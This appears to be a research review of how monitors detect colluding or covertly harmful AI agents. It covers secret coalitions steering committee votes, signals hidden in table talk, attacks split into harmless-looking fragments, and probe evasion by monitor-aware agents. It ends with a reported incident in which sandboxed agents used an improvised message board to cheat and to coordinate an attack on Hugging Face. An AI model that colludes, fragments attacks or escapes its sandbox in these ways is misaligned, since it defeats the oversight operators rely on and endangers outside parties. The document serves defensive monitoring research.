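Even at a threshold of 0.9, the monitor kept 42 of its 60 percentage points of protection in Hagag and colleagues' tests, although they write that a higher threshold gives up most of the security gain. A threshold of 0.8 looks like a reasonable compromise, but with 50 runs each, the difference between 12% and 20% could easily be chance.

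### How firm the collusion result is

The monitor made no measurable difference to collusion, but this result is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14 percentage points fewer successes to 14 more. Collusion succeeded 30% of the time without the monitor, so the monitor could have prevented almost half of those successes without the test showing it. It is much more certain that the monitor had a larger effect on the compromised agent, where the effect was 60 points larger, with an interval from 40 to 80.

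The monitor's instructions may explain part of this contrast, though I would not expect them to explain all of it. Hagag and colleagues told the monitor what kind of attack to look for, which an operator usually won't know in advance. Their published blocking criteria cover prompt injection and compromised agents but not collusion, so the monitor may have had less guidance in the collusion runs.

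The monitor caught the flawed code even though the criteria for compromised agents describe manipulative messages between agents, not flawed code. A fairer test would describe collusion to the monitor and let it read both agents' records together. This relates to the wider problem of judging fragments separately.

The attacks also followed fixed templates, but a real attacker could adapt to the monitor. Hagag and colleagues acknowledge that their results probably overstate how well the defences work. The 12% success rate for a compromised agent is therefore probably an underestimate.

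In a second collusion test, a ticket-allocation task, three quarters of the agents formed a coalition with a private channel and tried to get better results than the honest agents. With no defence, the coalition gained no advantage in any of the three ways the agents were connected, and in one it scored 6.1 points lower than the honest agents. Because there was no advantage for a defence to remove, the test can't show whether any defence works against successful collusion. The evidence that the monitor fails against collusion comes from the coding test alone.

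Newer models gained no stable advantage from colluding on this task either. Hagag and colleagues had to leave the monitor out of that comparison because agents spent so long waiting for its verdicts that they got only about 40% of their turns within the time limit.

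## Detecting agents that secretly coordinate

The monitor in ORBIT judged one action at a time, so its failure against the colluding pair doesn't show how well a monitor would do if it could read the whole conversation. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested monitors that read every public message from every agent. The best of these caught a quarter of the collusion attempts under a tight limit on false alarms.

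### A committee with a hidden coalition

Each test episode simulates a committee of three to eight agents that must choose between two options. The evidence favours one option. The agents discuss the case in public for four rounds, each writing one message per round, and then vote.

In a collusion attempt, some agents also receive a private brief in round one, two or three. It gives them a motive and tells them to steer the committee toward the other option, the target, without attracting notice. If there are at least two of them, they can also write to each other on a private channel. The monitor sees neither the brief nor the private channel, and it doesn't know how many agents collude. (Some attempts have only one colluder, which isn't collusion in the usual sense.)

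In one episode, a committee of four must decide whether a state should fix security holes in its voting software before an election or accept the vendor's assurances. Two members agree in private to play down the risk. One of them then writes in public that attackers could exploit the holes only under conditions hard to reproduce in a working system. On its own, the message reads like an independent technical opinion. Both colluders vote for the vendor's option, and both honest members vote against it.

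All the agents ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Mohsin and Rahman count an attempt as successful if every colluder voted for the target, which happened in 412 of the 1,000 attempts. Their main results cover all 1,000, because a monitor should also catch failed attempts.

The 1,900 harmless episodes include several kinds that resemble collusion in some respect:

| Harmless committee | Episodes | Sets off a monitor that reacts to |
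|---|---|---|
| Nobody has extra instructions | 700 | Ordinary discussion |
| Some agents coordinate in private for an honest reason | 600 | Private briefs and private conversations |
| Some agents receive the collusion brief and refuse | 300 | The collusion instruction itself |
| Some agents have a preference for the target that they may disclose | 150 | Arguments for the target |
| The chair openly favours the target on grounds of cost | 150 | Arguments for the target |

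The refusers get the same brief and the same invitation to the private channel as the colluders, but their prompt also includes a statement that they have decided not to take part, so they don't make that choice themselves.

Mohsin and Rahman repeated the experiment with a review board that decides whether to accept a software change. The change always hides a flaw, such as a missing access check, and the colluders want the board to approve the change anyway. This version has 504 collusion attempts among 1,476 episodes.

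### What monitors caught before the vote

Two language models, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-Small-24B, each read the public conversation and judged, for every agent, whether that agent was secretly coordinating with others to push an option they had agreed on beforehand. The probability of a "yes" was the agent's risk score. The prompt ruled out some behaviors as evidence, such as agreeing with the majority or openly holding a firm view.

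The other two text monitors were classifiers trained on labelled messages. One weighted single words and pairs of words, and the other was a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small language model. Each was tested on scenarios and instruction wordings that were not in its training data.

| Text monitor | Attempts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, Mistral-Small-24B | 25% | 0.67 |
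| Judge, Qwen3-14B | 10% | 0.67 |
| Word-count classifier | 20% | 0.68 |
| ModernBERT | 18% | 0.72 |

A 1% false-alarm rate allows 19 false alarms in the 1,900 harmless episodes. The two judges have the same AUROC, but one caught two and a half times as many attempts as the other. Both judges' figures are also slightly too high, because they use whichever way of combining the agents' scores worked best.

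At these rates, the Mistral judge would give an operator little protection. It would miss three quarters of collusion attempts, and if one discussion in a hundred involved collusion, only about a fifth of its alarms would be correct.

After the vote, both judges reached an AUROC of 0.97, though they hadn't become better at recognising collusion. A simple rule that flags any committee in which somebody voted for the target reached 0.990 without using a model. Every successful attempt includes votes for the target by definition, and honest committees rarely produce any, so the result of the vote indicates whether the members colluded. Mohsin and Rahman call this outcome leakage. A monitor that depends on it also flags collusion too late to change the decision.

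Part of the drop from 0.97 to 0.67 may come from which attempts were counted rather than from timing. The scores after the vote seem to include only successful attempts, while those before the vote also include failed ones, which left less evidence in public.

The leak also depends on the task. In the software version, honest review boards sometimes approve a flawed change by mistake, so a vote for the target is weaker evidence of collusion. The voting rule still reached an AUROC of 0.98 there, but caught only 15% of collusion at a 1% false-positive rate.

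### Why the public messages contained so little evidence

In 57% of the committee attempts and 52% of those in the software version, no colluder publicly argued for the target before the vote. A monitor that looks for an agent pushing the wrong option would find nothing in these attempts.

Most of these silent attempts failed, so they are less worrying than they sound. Only 19% of the successful attempts were silent, compared with about 84% of the failed ones (calculated from the same figures). An operator who cares mainly about preventing harm should therefore give more weight to the 19% figure, although more capable colluders might influence a decision without arguing for it.

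Mohsin and Rahman also tried to measure how much secret coordination any reader of the public messages could detect at best. A language model labelled every message by which option it argued for, if either. Three people labelled a sample of 60 messages, and their majority label matched the model's 97% of the time. A classifier then received every agent's stated position in every round, including any changes of position and the number of agents backing the target. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 5% of the attempts in the committee version and 36% in the software version.

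All four monitors in the table above caught 10% to 25% of attempts, so the 5% cannot be the upper bound for text monitors that Mohsin and Rahman take it to be. At most, it is an upper bound for monitors that look only at the positions agents take. The judges and trained classifiers could also use a message's tone, hedging and choice of evidence. Even among monitors that use only positions, the 5% classifier may not be the best. Scoring each committee by its strongest public argument for the target gave a slightly higher AUROC (0.71 against 0.68), though it caught only 1% of attempts at the strict threshold.

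Silence explains only some of the misses. The position classifier caught none of the silent attempts, so the 5% it caught must all come from the 43% in which a colluder did argue for the target. It therefore missed about eight out of nine of those. Honest agents sometimes argue for the target too, and 300 of the harmless episodes encourage this, so a monitor limited to 19 false alarms can't flag every agent that does it.

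Other colluders could leave even less evidence than these did. Mohsin and Rahman note that, in theory, agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no one could detect them from the text alone. Agents may also reveal little while they look for partners. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found that monitors from three frontier model families, at a 5% false-positive rate, usually missed most of the successful contacts between would-be colluders.

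### A stronger judge

Mohsin and Rahman used small models as judges in the committee test and didn't try the largest commercial ones. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a small test with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5. The 50 committee scenarios come from their benchmark, NARCBench.

The test uses a simulated blackjack table with four players. In half of the 40 games, one player keeps track of which cards have gone and secretly tells a partner, through ordinary-looking table talk, when the odds are good. The partner then bets more. Qwen3-32B and Claude Sonnet 5 each judged the conversations with different amounts of help:

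| Help given to the judge | Qwen3-32B: caught, of 20 | Qwen3-32B: false alarms, of 20 | Claude Sonnet 5: caught, of 20 | Claude Sonnet 5: false alarms, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general request to watch for anything suspicious | 1 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| A description of the threat | 3 | 0 | 19 | 9 |
| The description and examples of similar games | 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Examples from the committee scenarios | 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

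A stronger model helped, but only when it was told roughly what to look for. With a general request it flagged every game, so its flags didn't show which games involved collusion. It got a perfect result only when given examples of the same kind of collusion, which few operators will have before an attack. Operators are more likely to have examples of a different kind, and with those Claude caught just over half.

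The test is too small to compare with the committee results. Even if a judge raises no false alarms in 20 harmless games, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 14%.

The bets contained evidence of coordination that was missing from the conversation. The partner's bets rose and fell with the card count, with an average correlation of 0.42, while the other players' correlations were close to zero. A check that compared bets with cards might therefore have caught some of the pairs without interpreting the conversation. It would have needed several bets first, and in some games the partner followed the signals badly or not at all.

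### Looking inside the model

An activation probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, so it doesn't depend on what an agent writes in public. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes text, and they represent what the model has taken in so far. The probe learns which patterns in those numbers go with some property, such as deception. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, so the planner's operator could probe its own agents if they ran on an open model, but not another company's vendor agent.

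The probe that Mohsin and Rahman use takes the activations at the end of a public message from layers 16, 18 and 20 of the model's 40. In each layer it calculates a weighted sum, with weights learned in training, and then averages the three:

*s* = (*w*₁₆·*h*₁₆ + *w*₁₈·*h*₁₈ + *w*₂₀·*h*₂₀) / 3

Here *h* is the list of activations, adjusted to a common scale, and *w* is the list of weights. The monitor converts *s* to the number of standard deviations above the average for harmless messages, so a score of 3 is very unusual for a harmless message.

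The monitor still has to turn the agents' scores into one decision about the group. It can simply use the highest score. Alternatively, it can search for the subgroup *C* that stands out most from the other agents:

*S*(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score outside *C*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|rest|)

|*C*| and |rest| are the numbers of agents inside and outside the subgroup. In an invented example, five agents score 3.0, 2.6, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1. Singling out the top agent gives *S* = 2.0, the top two give 2.9 and the top three give 2.1, so the monitor suspects the top two. This method doesn't need to know the size of the coalition in advance. One of the methods in NARCBench subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits its standard group of four agents with two colluders. Mohsin and Rahman found that it broke down with larger coalitions.

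Rose and colleagues trained probes on committee discussions and tested them on four open models. On new committee scenarios, the best method reached an AUROC of 1.00 with every model. On the blackjack games, which were not used in training, the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00.

They were less successful on six other tasks, which included reviewing code, recommending stocks and writing news articles. The average AUROC across the five methods ranged from 0.64 for the weakest model to 0.87 for the strongest, Llama-3.1-70B. With Llama, the best method caught only 38% of the collusion at a 1% false-positive rate. That figure is uncertain because there were at most 36 harmless episodes. As Mohsin and Rahman point out, a 1% rate on so few episodes means no false alarms.

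### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

Every colluding agent in NARCBench had an instruction to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore have earned its near-perfect score by detecting the instruction, regardless of whether the agent decided to follow it.

The refusers were included to test this. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman found the same weakness in their reconstruction of AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. The reconstruction flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that coordinated for honest reasons, but only 19% of agents given no extra instructions.

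An improved probe had the refusers and the other harmless committees among its negative training examples. Before the vote, it caught 86% of the attempts at a 1% false-positive rate, more than three times as many as the best text monitor. It also separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00.

But the refusers' prompts contain an extra sentence, so the probe could be detecting a brief that comes without that sentence. To find out, Mohsin and Rahman removed the brief and the private messages from the model's input and scored the same public messages again. The AUROC for colluders against refusers fell in every setting:

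| Setting | With the brief | Without the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Committee, Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Committee, Mistral-Small-24B | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Software review, Qwen3-14B | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Removing the brief also gives the probe a kind of input it never saw in training, which could explain part of the drop. Another comparison avoids this problem by leaving the input unchanged. Some agents in the collusion episodes received the brief but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The probe flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted and 5% of those with refusers. It evidently responds to more than the presence of an instruction, but the agent's actions affect its output less than they should.

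Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probe mostly detects an active goal that the agent hasn't rejected. An experiment on the model's internals gives this some support. When colluders wrote with the probe's target pattern erased, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26%. Erasing a random pattern made no such difference. Adding the target pattern to refusers, however, did not make them collude.

### How useful an instruction detector is

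An alarm for a received instruction can still be useful. The operator of the travel group would want to know if someone had slipped a collusion brief into the research agent's input, even if the agent refused it. In a live version of the test, the alarm caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, usually in the same round the brief arrived, and went off in 0.8% of harmless episodes.

The alarm is much weaker evidence about what an agent has done. The subgroup search identified the coalition's members almost perfectly, but mainly because they were the agents that had received the brief. An operator who quarantined every agent it flagged could punish one that had received the brief but ignored it.

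A probe may still help when the monitor can read the agents' prompts. Mohsin and Rahman tried a word-count classifier on the prompts and private messages, and it caught 49% of the committee attempts, while the probe caught 86%. The probe could recognise a brief in unfamiliar wording, which the classifier often missed. They didn't give the prompts to a language-model judge, which would probably handle new wordings far better than word counts.

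### Training a probe on decisions

To detect an agent's decision to join a secret scheme, Mohsin and Rahman ran 900 episodes in which the instructions let each agent choose. In these, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. Since all of them had the same instructions, a probe trained to separate the two groups can't succeed by detecting the instructions.

On new scenarios, this decision probe separated clear-cut joiners (agents that had agreed in private and also voted for the target) from refusers with an AUROC of 0.98. Once the brief was gone, it also separated the original colluders from the refusers better than the earlier probe did, at 0.73 against 0.61. The agent's decision therefore leaves some trace in its activations.

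The trace was too weak for a reliable alarm. At a 1% false-positive rate, the decision probe caught 19% of the committee attempts. Adding several kinds of harmless episodes to its training raised this to 45%, compared with 25% for the best text monitor. Mohsin and Rahman describe the 45% result as exploratory.

Most of the probe's worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated for honest reasons. It seems to have partly learned to recognise private agreement, whether or not the plan is harmful. More training examples of the same kind probably wouldn't fix this, because performance barely changed as the number of joiners in the training data grew.

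### A goal without an instruction

Agents can also acquire a hidden goal through training, with no suspicious text in their prompts. Mohsin and Rahman simulated this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on replies from colluders who had acted on their brief, with the brief removed, and another copy on replies from honest coordinators. In the pilot, agents using the colluders' copy voted for the target 96% of the time, and those using the honest copy never did.

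The original probe, trained only on agents with instructions, separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC was 0.991 on messages written before any of the colluders had publicly argued for the target, when no one could have identified them from their stated positions. So the probe can detect something besides an instruction.

At the threshold from the committee test, however, it flagged every group with the hidden goal, along with 21% of the groups using the honest copy and 28% of those using the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms at its own threshold but caught only 14% of the groups with the hidden goal, so neither would have worked without recalibration.

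The probes may also have detected something other than a goal, such as a way of arguing that the model picked up from fine-tuning on colluders' replies. The test covers only ten scenarios, and the agents voted for the target quite openly, so the results might differ for agents that pursue a trained goal more subtly.

### Thresholds that drift

Thresholds were also unreliable in less extreme conditions. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised many more false alarms on unfamiliar tools, and collusion probes were sensitive even to new phrasing. Mohsin and Rahman wrote every instruction in five wordings and tested each probe on a wording held out from its training. Honest agents with a private brief scored higher than expected on the new wording, so a threshold chosen in the usual way produced more false alarms than intended.

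Setting the threshold using another wording that was also absent from the probe's training data largely solved the problem. A threshold meant to give a 1% false-positive rate then gave 1.0%, and one meant to give 5% gave 5.6%. At the 1% setting, the monitor still caught 86% of attempts. An operator could similarly calibrate on harmless traffic that differs from the training data, though real instructions vary far more than five wordings written by one person.

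Changing the task had a larger effect. A probe trained on the committee task still ranked the software-review episodes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994, but a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate produced 2.5% on the new task. A probe trained on software review and tested on the committee task had an AUROC of 0.966 and a false-positive rate of 4.0%. An operator can correct the threshold by recalibrating on harmless traffic from the new task, without any examples of collusion.

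Agents that know about the monitor can also shift its scores. When Mohsin and Rahman told all the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and activations, recall fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Most of the loss came from a drop in scores for both honest agents and colluders, and a new threshold recovered much of it. False alarms nearly disappeared, so an operator watching only for those might not notice the problem. Agents trained to evade a probe might do so more effectively, but Mohsin and Rahman didn't test this.

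### When agents collude in the open

All of these colluders had been instructed to collude or had learned from agents that had. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied agents that began to collude on their own while reviewing each other's work. When Mohsin and Rahman tried their monitors on those episodes, the results reversed. A word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89, while the probe scored 0.50, no better than chance. The agents had discussed the collusion openly in their messages, so a monitor could detect it from the words alone. The probe was not retrained for these episodes, which put it at a disadvantage, but operators will often have to use a probe on behaviour it wasn't trained for.

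Rose and colleagues got a different result when they recreated this kind of setting with Qwen3-32B. Two agents had to accept or reject each other's work over ten rounds, but a bug kept them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent colluded by the benchmark's definition. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the agents' reasons for their verdicts and their later reflections for any mention of collusion, and found one in only 2 of the 229 rounds. The best of the five probe methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were at chance.

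The two results may not contradict each other. The agents came from different runs, and a word-count classifier can use any phrase that tends to accompany collusion, whereas Claude was looking for reasoning that stated it. Messages between the agents may also contain more evidence than the explanations they give afterwards. Rose and colleagues add that some of their 229 cases may not be deliberate, since an agent that approves work it can't check may just have poor judgement. In those cases, the messages would contain no plan for a monitor to find.

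## Harm that no single message contains

Messages that are harmless individually can be harmful together, even when only one agent is misbehaving. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is not allowed to transfer $9,500 and instead makes three transfers of $3,100, with ordinary messages in between. A monitor that checks each transfer separately misses the violation, because only the total breaks the rule.

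Private information can add up the same way. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes three agents that answer questions from separate tables. One table matches customer numbers to names, another matches customer numbers to medical purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. No single answer reveals much, but someone who collects all three answers can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for heart trouble.

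Whether a monitor can catch harm that no single message contains depends on its observation window, a term from *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) for how much the monitor sees when it must judge. The window could be one message, a conversation or the assembled result. The monitor in ORBIT, for example, had a window of one action.

In Patil and colleagues' tests, sharing records of earlier requests seems to have helped agents mainly by letting them refuse more selectively. Agents that reasoned alone about each request blocked only 31–39% of the sensitive ones when they ran on Qwen3-32B or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that pooled their records, and could each veto an answer, blocked 86–90%, but they also had a list of sensitive items, which the first group lacked. Agents with the list and only their own records blocked even more (89–97%) when told to work out what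 the questioner might be after. However, they completed only 53–62% of harmless tasks, compared with 66–70% for the agents that pooled records.

### A limit on monitors that see one fragment

Hu and Wang prove a limit on any monitor that sees one fragment of an attack at a time. The limit depends on the total variation distance between attack fragments and harmless messages. This distance is the largest difference any flagging rule can achieve between the share of attack fragments it flags and the share of harmless messages it flags. It is 0 if the two kinds of message have the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap.

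If the distance is at most ε, then for any such monitor

recall − false-positive rate ≤ ε

This limit holds because every monitor, however it works inside, flags some messages and passes the rest, so it is one of the rules that the distance already covers. Its recall minus its false-positive rate therefore can't be larger than the largest difference any rule achieves. Making some decisions at random doesn't help, because that only averages over several rules. A more capable model can get closer to the limit but can't exceed it.

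With ε = 0.05 and a false-positive rate of 1%, recall cannot exceed 6%.

An invented example shows where an ε of 0.05 might come from. Suppose a monitor can tell only what kind of message the vendor has sent:

| Kind of message | Harmless messages | Attack fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 60% | 57% |
| Question | 30% | 28% |
| Payment request | 10% | 15% |

The best rule is to flag payment requests. It catches 15% of attack fragments and has a false-positive rate of 10%, a difference of 0.05. To lower the false-positive rate to 1%, the monitor could flag one payment request in ten at random, but it would then catch only 1.5% of attack fragments. The 6% limit is an upper bound, and a real monitor may fall well short of it.

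Recall stays low even if the monitor checks every fragment separately and raises an alarm when any one looks bad. With three fragments and the same figures, recall is at most 3 × (1% + 5%) = 18%, while the false-positive rate can rise to 3%.

A monitor that evaluates the fragments together avoids the limit on evaluating them separately, because a combination can be rare even when each part is common. For example, many people make a $3,100 payment, but few make three to the same stranger in one afternoon.

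*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measured how far language models fall below the ceiling. In this test, an assistant tells a customer a personal detail, and the monitor must decide whether the detail belongs to somebody else. Xu built the cases so that the distance ε was known exactly, and scored monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases passed. The ceiling on balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ε.

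At a distance of 0, nine language models scored about 50%, the best possible score. At a distance of 1, the leaks were obvious, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. A 20-line program got every case right, but the models averaged 60.9%. When one added sentence told the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. This suggests that a monitor can miss evidence in its window because nobody told it what to check. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer ones may need less prompting.

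### What happened when the local evidence disappeared

A detector can still catch an attack that has been split into pieces. Hu and Wang tested the prompt-injection detector that comes with AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking agents. When they simply split the attack, the detector still distinguished the fragments from harmless tool results fairly well. It failed only when no fragment contained evidence of the attack on its own.

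| What the monitor scored | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Single fragments after simple division | 0.82–0.84 |
| Single fragments with no local evidence | about 0.50 |
| The same fragments joined into one text | about 0.50 |
| How the fragments relate to each other | 1.00 |

The view in the last row scores whether the pieces can be grouped and ordered into a single object. Its result shows that the missing evidence was in the relations between fragments. The perfect score is probably due partly to how well the check suits this particular attack. Honest agents also produce pieces that fit together, such as three parts of one itinerary, and an operator would need to know how often those set off false alarms.

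In a second experiment, Hu and Wang trained a small statistical model only on harmless assembled outputs. It reached an average AUROC of 0.874 on unseen types of attack. As with other monitors, its recall was less impressive than its AUROC. It caught 25% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate and 6% at a 1% rate.

It relied mostly on how closely the assembled text resembled program code, which limits where it could work. When the harmless traffic was real coding work, a monitor using the same cue nearly always ranked that work as more suspicious than the attack (AUROC 0.09). On a harmful instruction written in plain language, a version of the model restricted to code-related words scored 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. The individual fragments in this experiment also contained evidence of the attack. A simple check for code in single fragments separated them perfectly, although the statistical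 monitor that Hu and Wang used for comparison could not.

The main experiments use only three fragments within a single task and one family of harmful programs, which send private data to an outsider. The limit applies to any kind of message, but it meaningfully restricts a monitor only when ε is small. Hu and Wang didn't measure ε, but their results imply that it wasn't always small. In their main test, a monitor reading single fragments still reached an AUROC of 0.60 on the best-hidden attacks, so ε was at least 0.1.

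In a supplementary test that varied the number of fragments, the single-fragment monitor had an AUROC of 0.00 with two, three or five fragments, meaning it gave every attack a lower score than every harmless run. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have caught every attack. The fragments were therefore distinguishable from harmless traffic, but the monitor scored the difference in the wrong direction.

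### Why more context is not enough

Seeing all the fragments helps only if the monitor can interpret them. For example, a monitor may have access to every file in a shared folder, but if it can't open the spreadsheets, it can't add up the payments listed in them.

Hu and Wang measured this on 50 attacks whose content was in a form an ordinary monitor couldn't read. They set each monitor to flag about 5% of harmless runs.

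| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Reads single fragments | 0 |
| Reads all fragments as they are | 0 |
| AgentDojo's detector, reading the full record | 10 |
| Language model asked to reconstruct the content | 6 |
| Reads the assembled content in a readable form | 50 |

The check in the last row relied on knowing in advance how to make the content readable, which an operator usually wouldn't know. Hu and Wang therefore treat it as the best possible case rather than a product. They conclude that the unsolved problem is finding the right form of the content to inspect.

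The score of 6 for the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, may slightly understate its ability to detect these attacks, because it is based on the text the model reconstructed, which was mostly wrong. When the model only had to classify whether the fragments hid something, it flagged 76% of the attacks and 34% of the harmless runs. That false alarm rate is far too high for practical use, but the results are well above chance, so the model detected some sign of hidden content that it couldn't reconstruct.

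Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests to one agent. A monitor that read only the agent's current message reached an AUROC of 0.904, and one that read the whole conversation reached 0.960. At a false-positive rate of up to 10%, the first caught 78% of the harmful tasks and the second caught 96%.

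The narrow window did well because the agent's own actions often became openly harmful along the way. In one case, the user's requests looked innocent, but at message 14 the agent drafted an email to trick people into giving up their passwords. It did not send the stolen data to the attacker until message 68.

On prompt injections, however, the whole-conversation monitor scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. It was judging whether the tasks in the conversation added up to something harmful. Instructing it to judge the agent's latest action instead, with the same window, raised the score to 0.985.

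Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first alarm came on time, meaning between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the harm. The whole-conversation monitor was on time in 17% of the harmful tasks, and its action-focused version in 43%. The best monitor, which picked out relevant quotations and scored only those, was on time in 50%. Nearly all the mistimed alarms were too early.

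Some operators won't mind an early alarm, since it still prevents the harm, but it can interrupt an agent that was about to refuse. With most of the models tested, action-focused monitors had still raised an alarm in 28–48% of the cases where the agent declined at the first harmful step. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and tool results in this benchmark, so the rates could differ on real traffic.

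A monitor's window can also extend across conversations. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations from different user accounts and passes a group to a language model when enough mild suspicion has built up. In tests with ten harmless conversations for each hostile one, it caught 81–87% of attacks spread across accounts, at false-positive rates of 2.4–3.1%. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught 75% at 2.7%.

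With a hundred harmless conversations for each hostile one, the grouping monitor had a recall of 66% and the other monitor 55%, both at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Both monitors did worse as attacks became rarer, and attacks would be even rarer in most real systems.

Brown and colleagues then had six people attack the monitor for two months. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Extra history within the same conversation helped only for the first few thousand tokens.

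### Keeping track of a long history

A long record can even make a monitor worse. Yang and colleagues tested this on records of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays the friends she owes money to. They lengthened the records with ordinary email and file searches, up to more than 50,000 tokens, and inserted one of four violations:

| What the monitor must do | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
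| Find a detail | The agent pays an address that is one letter off |
| Track roles | The user asks to pay the logistics lead, Jake, and the agent pays Olivia |
| Add up transfers | The agent makes three payments of $3,100 instead of a prohibited $9,500 |
| Remember a constraint | The user allows spending only on the resort, and the agent uses the dining budget |

The monitor read the whole record and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. Each harmful record had a harmless twin that differed only in the violation, so the gap between their average scores measures how well the monitor detected the violation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to about zero in records longer than 50,000 tokens. Past 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes scored harmless records higher than harmful ones, which explains the "paranoid" in the title.

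Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess every record of divided transfers up to 40,000 tokens long, and 80–87% of the longer ones. Yang and colleagues think it often mistook the monitoring task for a request to help with money laundering. An operator who counts refusals as "no alarm" would miss all the refused cases, so it is safer to treat refusals as unresolved, as Gosmar and Dahl do with invalid scores.

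Splitting the work between two models raised the gap above 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, even in the longest records. The first model reads the whole record and fills in a short ledger of relevant facts, such as the recipient and amount of each payment. The second reads only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. The first model also stopped refusing, because its instructions call for facts in neutral terms.

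Some of this improvement probably comes from better instructions rather than from the ledger. The first model got separate instructions for each violation. The ordinary monitor got only a general request to find suspicious behaviour and a statement that actions without explicit authorisation aren't suspicious, which could have made it less likely to flag a wrong payment. A fairer comparison would give both monitors the same description of each violation.

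The ledger worked less well on divided transfers, which the second model sometimes gave low scores. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the neutral wording. Another possible cause is that the ledger lists recipients and amounts but not the limit that the payments were split to avoid. Three payments to one person aren't suspicious unless the judge knows that the total is prohibited.

All seven models in the test were from the Claude 3.5 to 4.5 families, and newer models may handle long records better. Length also doesn't affect every model equally. Xu lengthened agent sessions from 2 to 64 turns and gave the monitors a second run to compare, along with a rule for comparing them. As the sessions grew longer, two of seven models got worse, one of them by 39 points, while the other five held steady or improved.

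### High scores for the wrong reason

A monitor can also score well without recognising any harm. Hu and Wang trained a classifier on R-Judge, the benchmark of real agent interactions on which GPT-5.2 did so well, using only the length of each record. It reached an AUROC of 0.940, nearly as high as a classifier given the full text. Harmful and harmless records in R-Judge evidently differ in length. When Hu and Wang tested the length-based classifier on attacks of the same length as the harmless records, its AUROC fell to 0.50.

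GPT-5.2 was not necessarily measuring length. A classifier trained on a benchmark's labels will pick up any shortcut they contain, while a language model that only follows a prompt has had less chance to learn it. But the benchmark score alone can't show whether GPT-5.2 relied on length. An operator can run the same check on its own test data by training a classifier on length alone. If that classifier does about as well as the monitor, the operator needs to match the test data for length before the monitor's score means much.

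Language models aren't reliable at finding such shortcuts. Xu had two models review an early version of the leak test, and both approved all 40 scenarios. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance by always suspecting the larger number. Correcting the bias overturned three of Xu's findings.

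## Monitoring in real deployments and after incidents

In an experiment, the monitor normally receives every message it has to judge, but in a real deployment it may not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with each other exchanged tens of thousands of messages on a board they had improvised. They used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

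OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

### How the agents came to communicate

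OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a string of text as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an enclosed environment with restricted network access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

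Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. More than 50 agents joined the main board within hours of its first message on July 8. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

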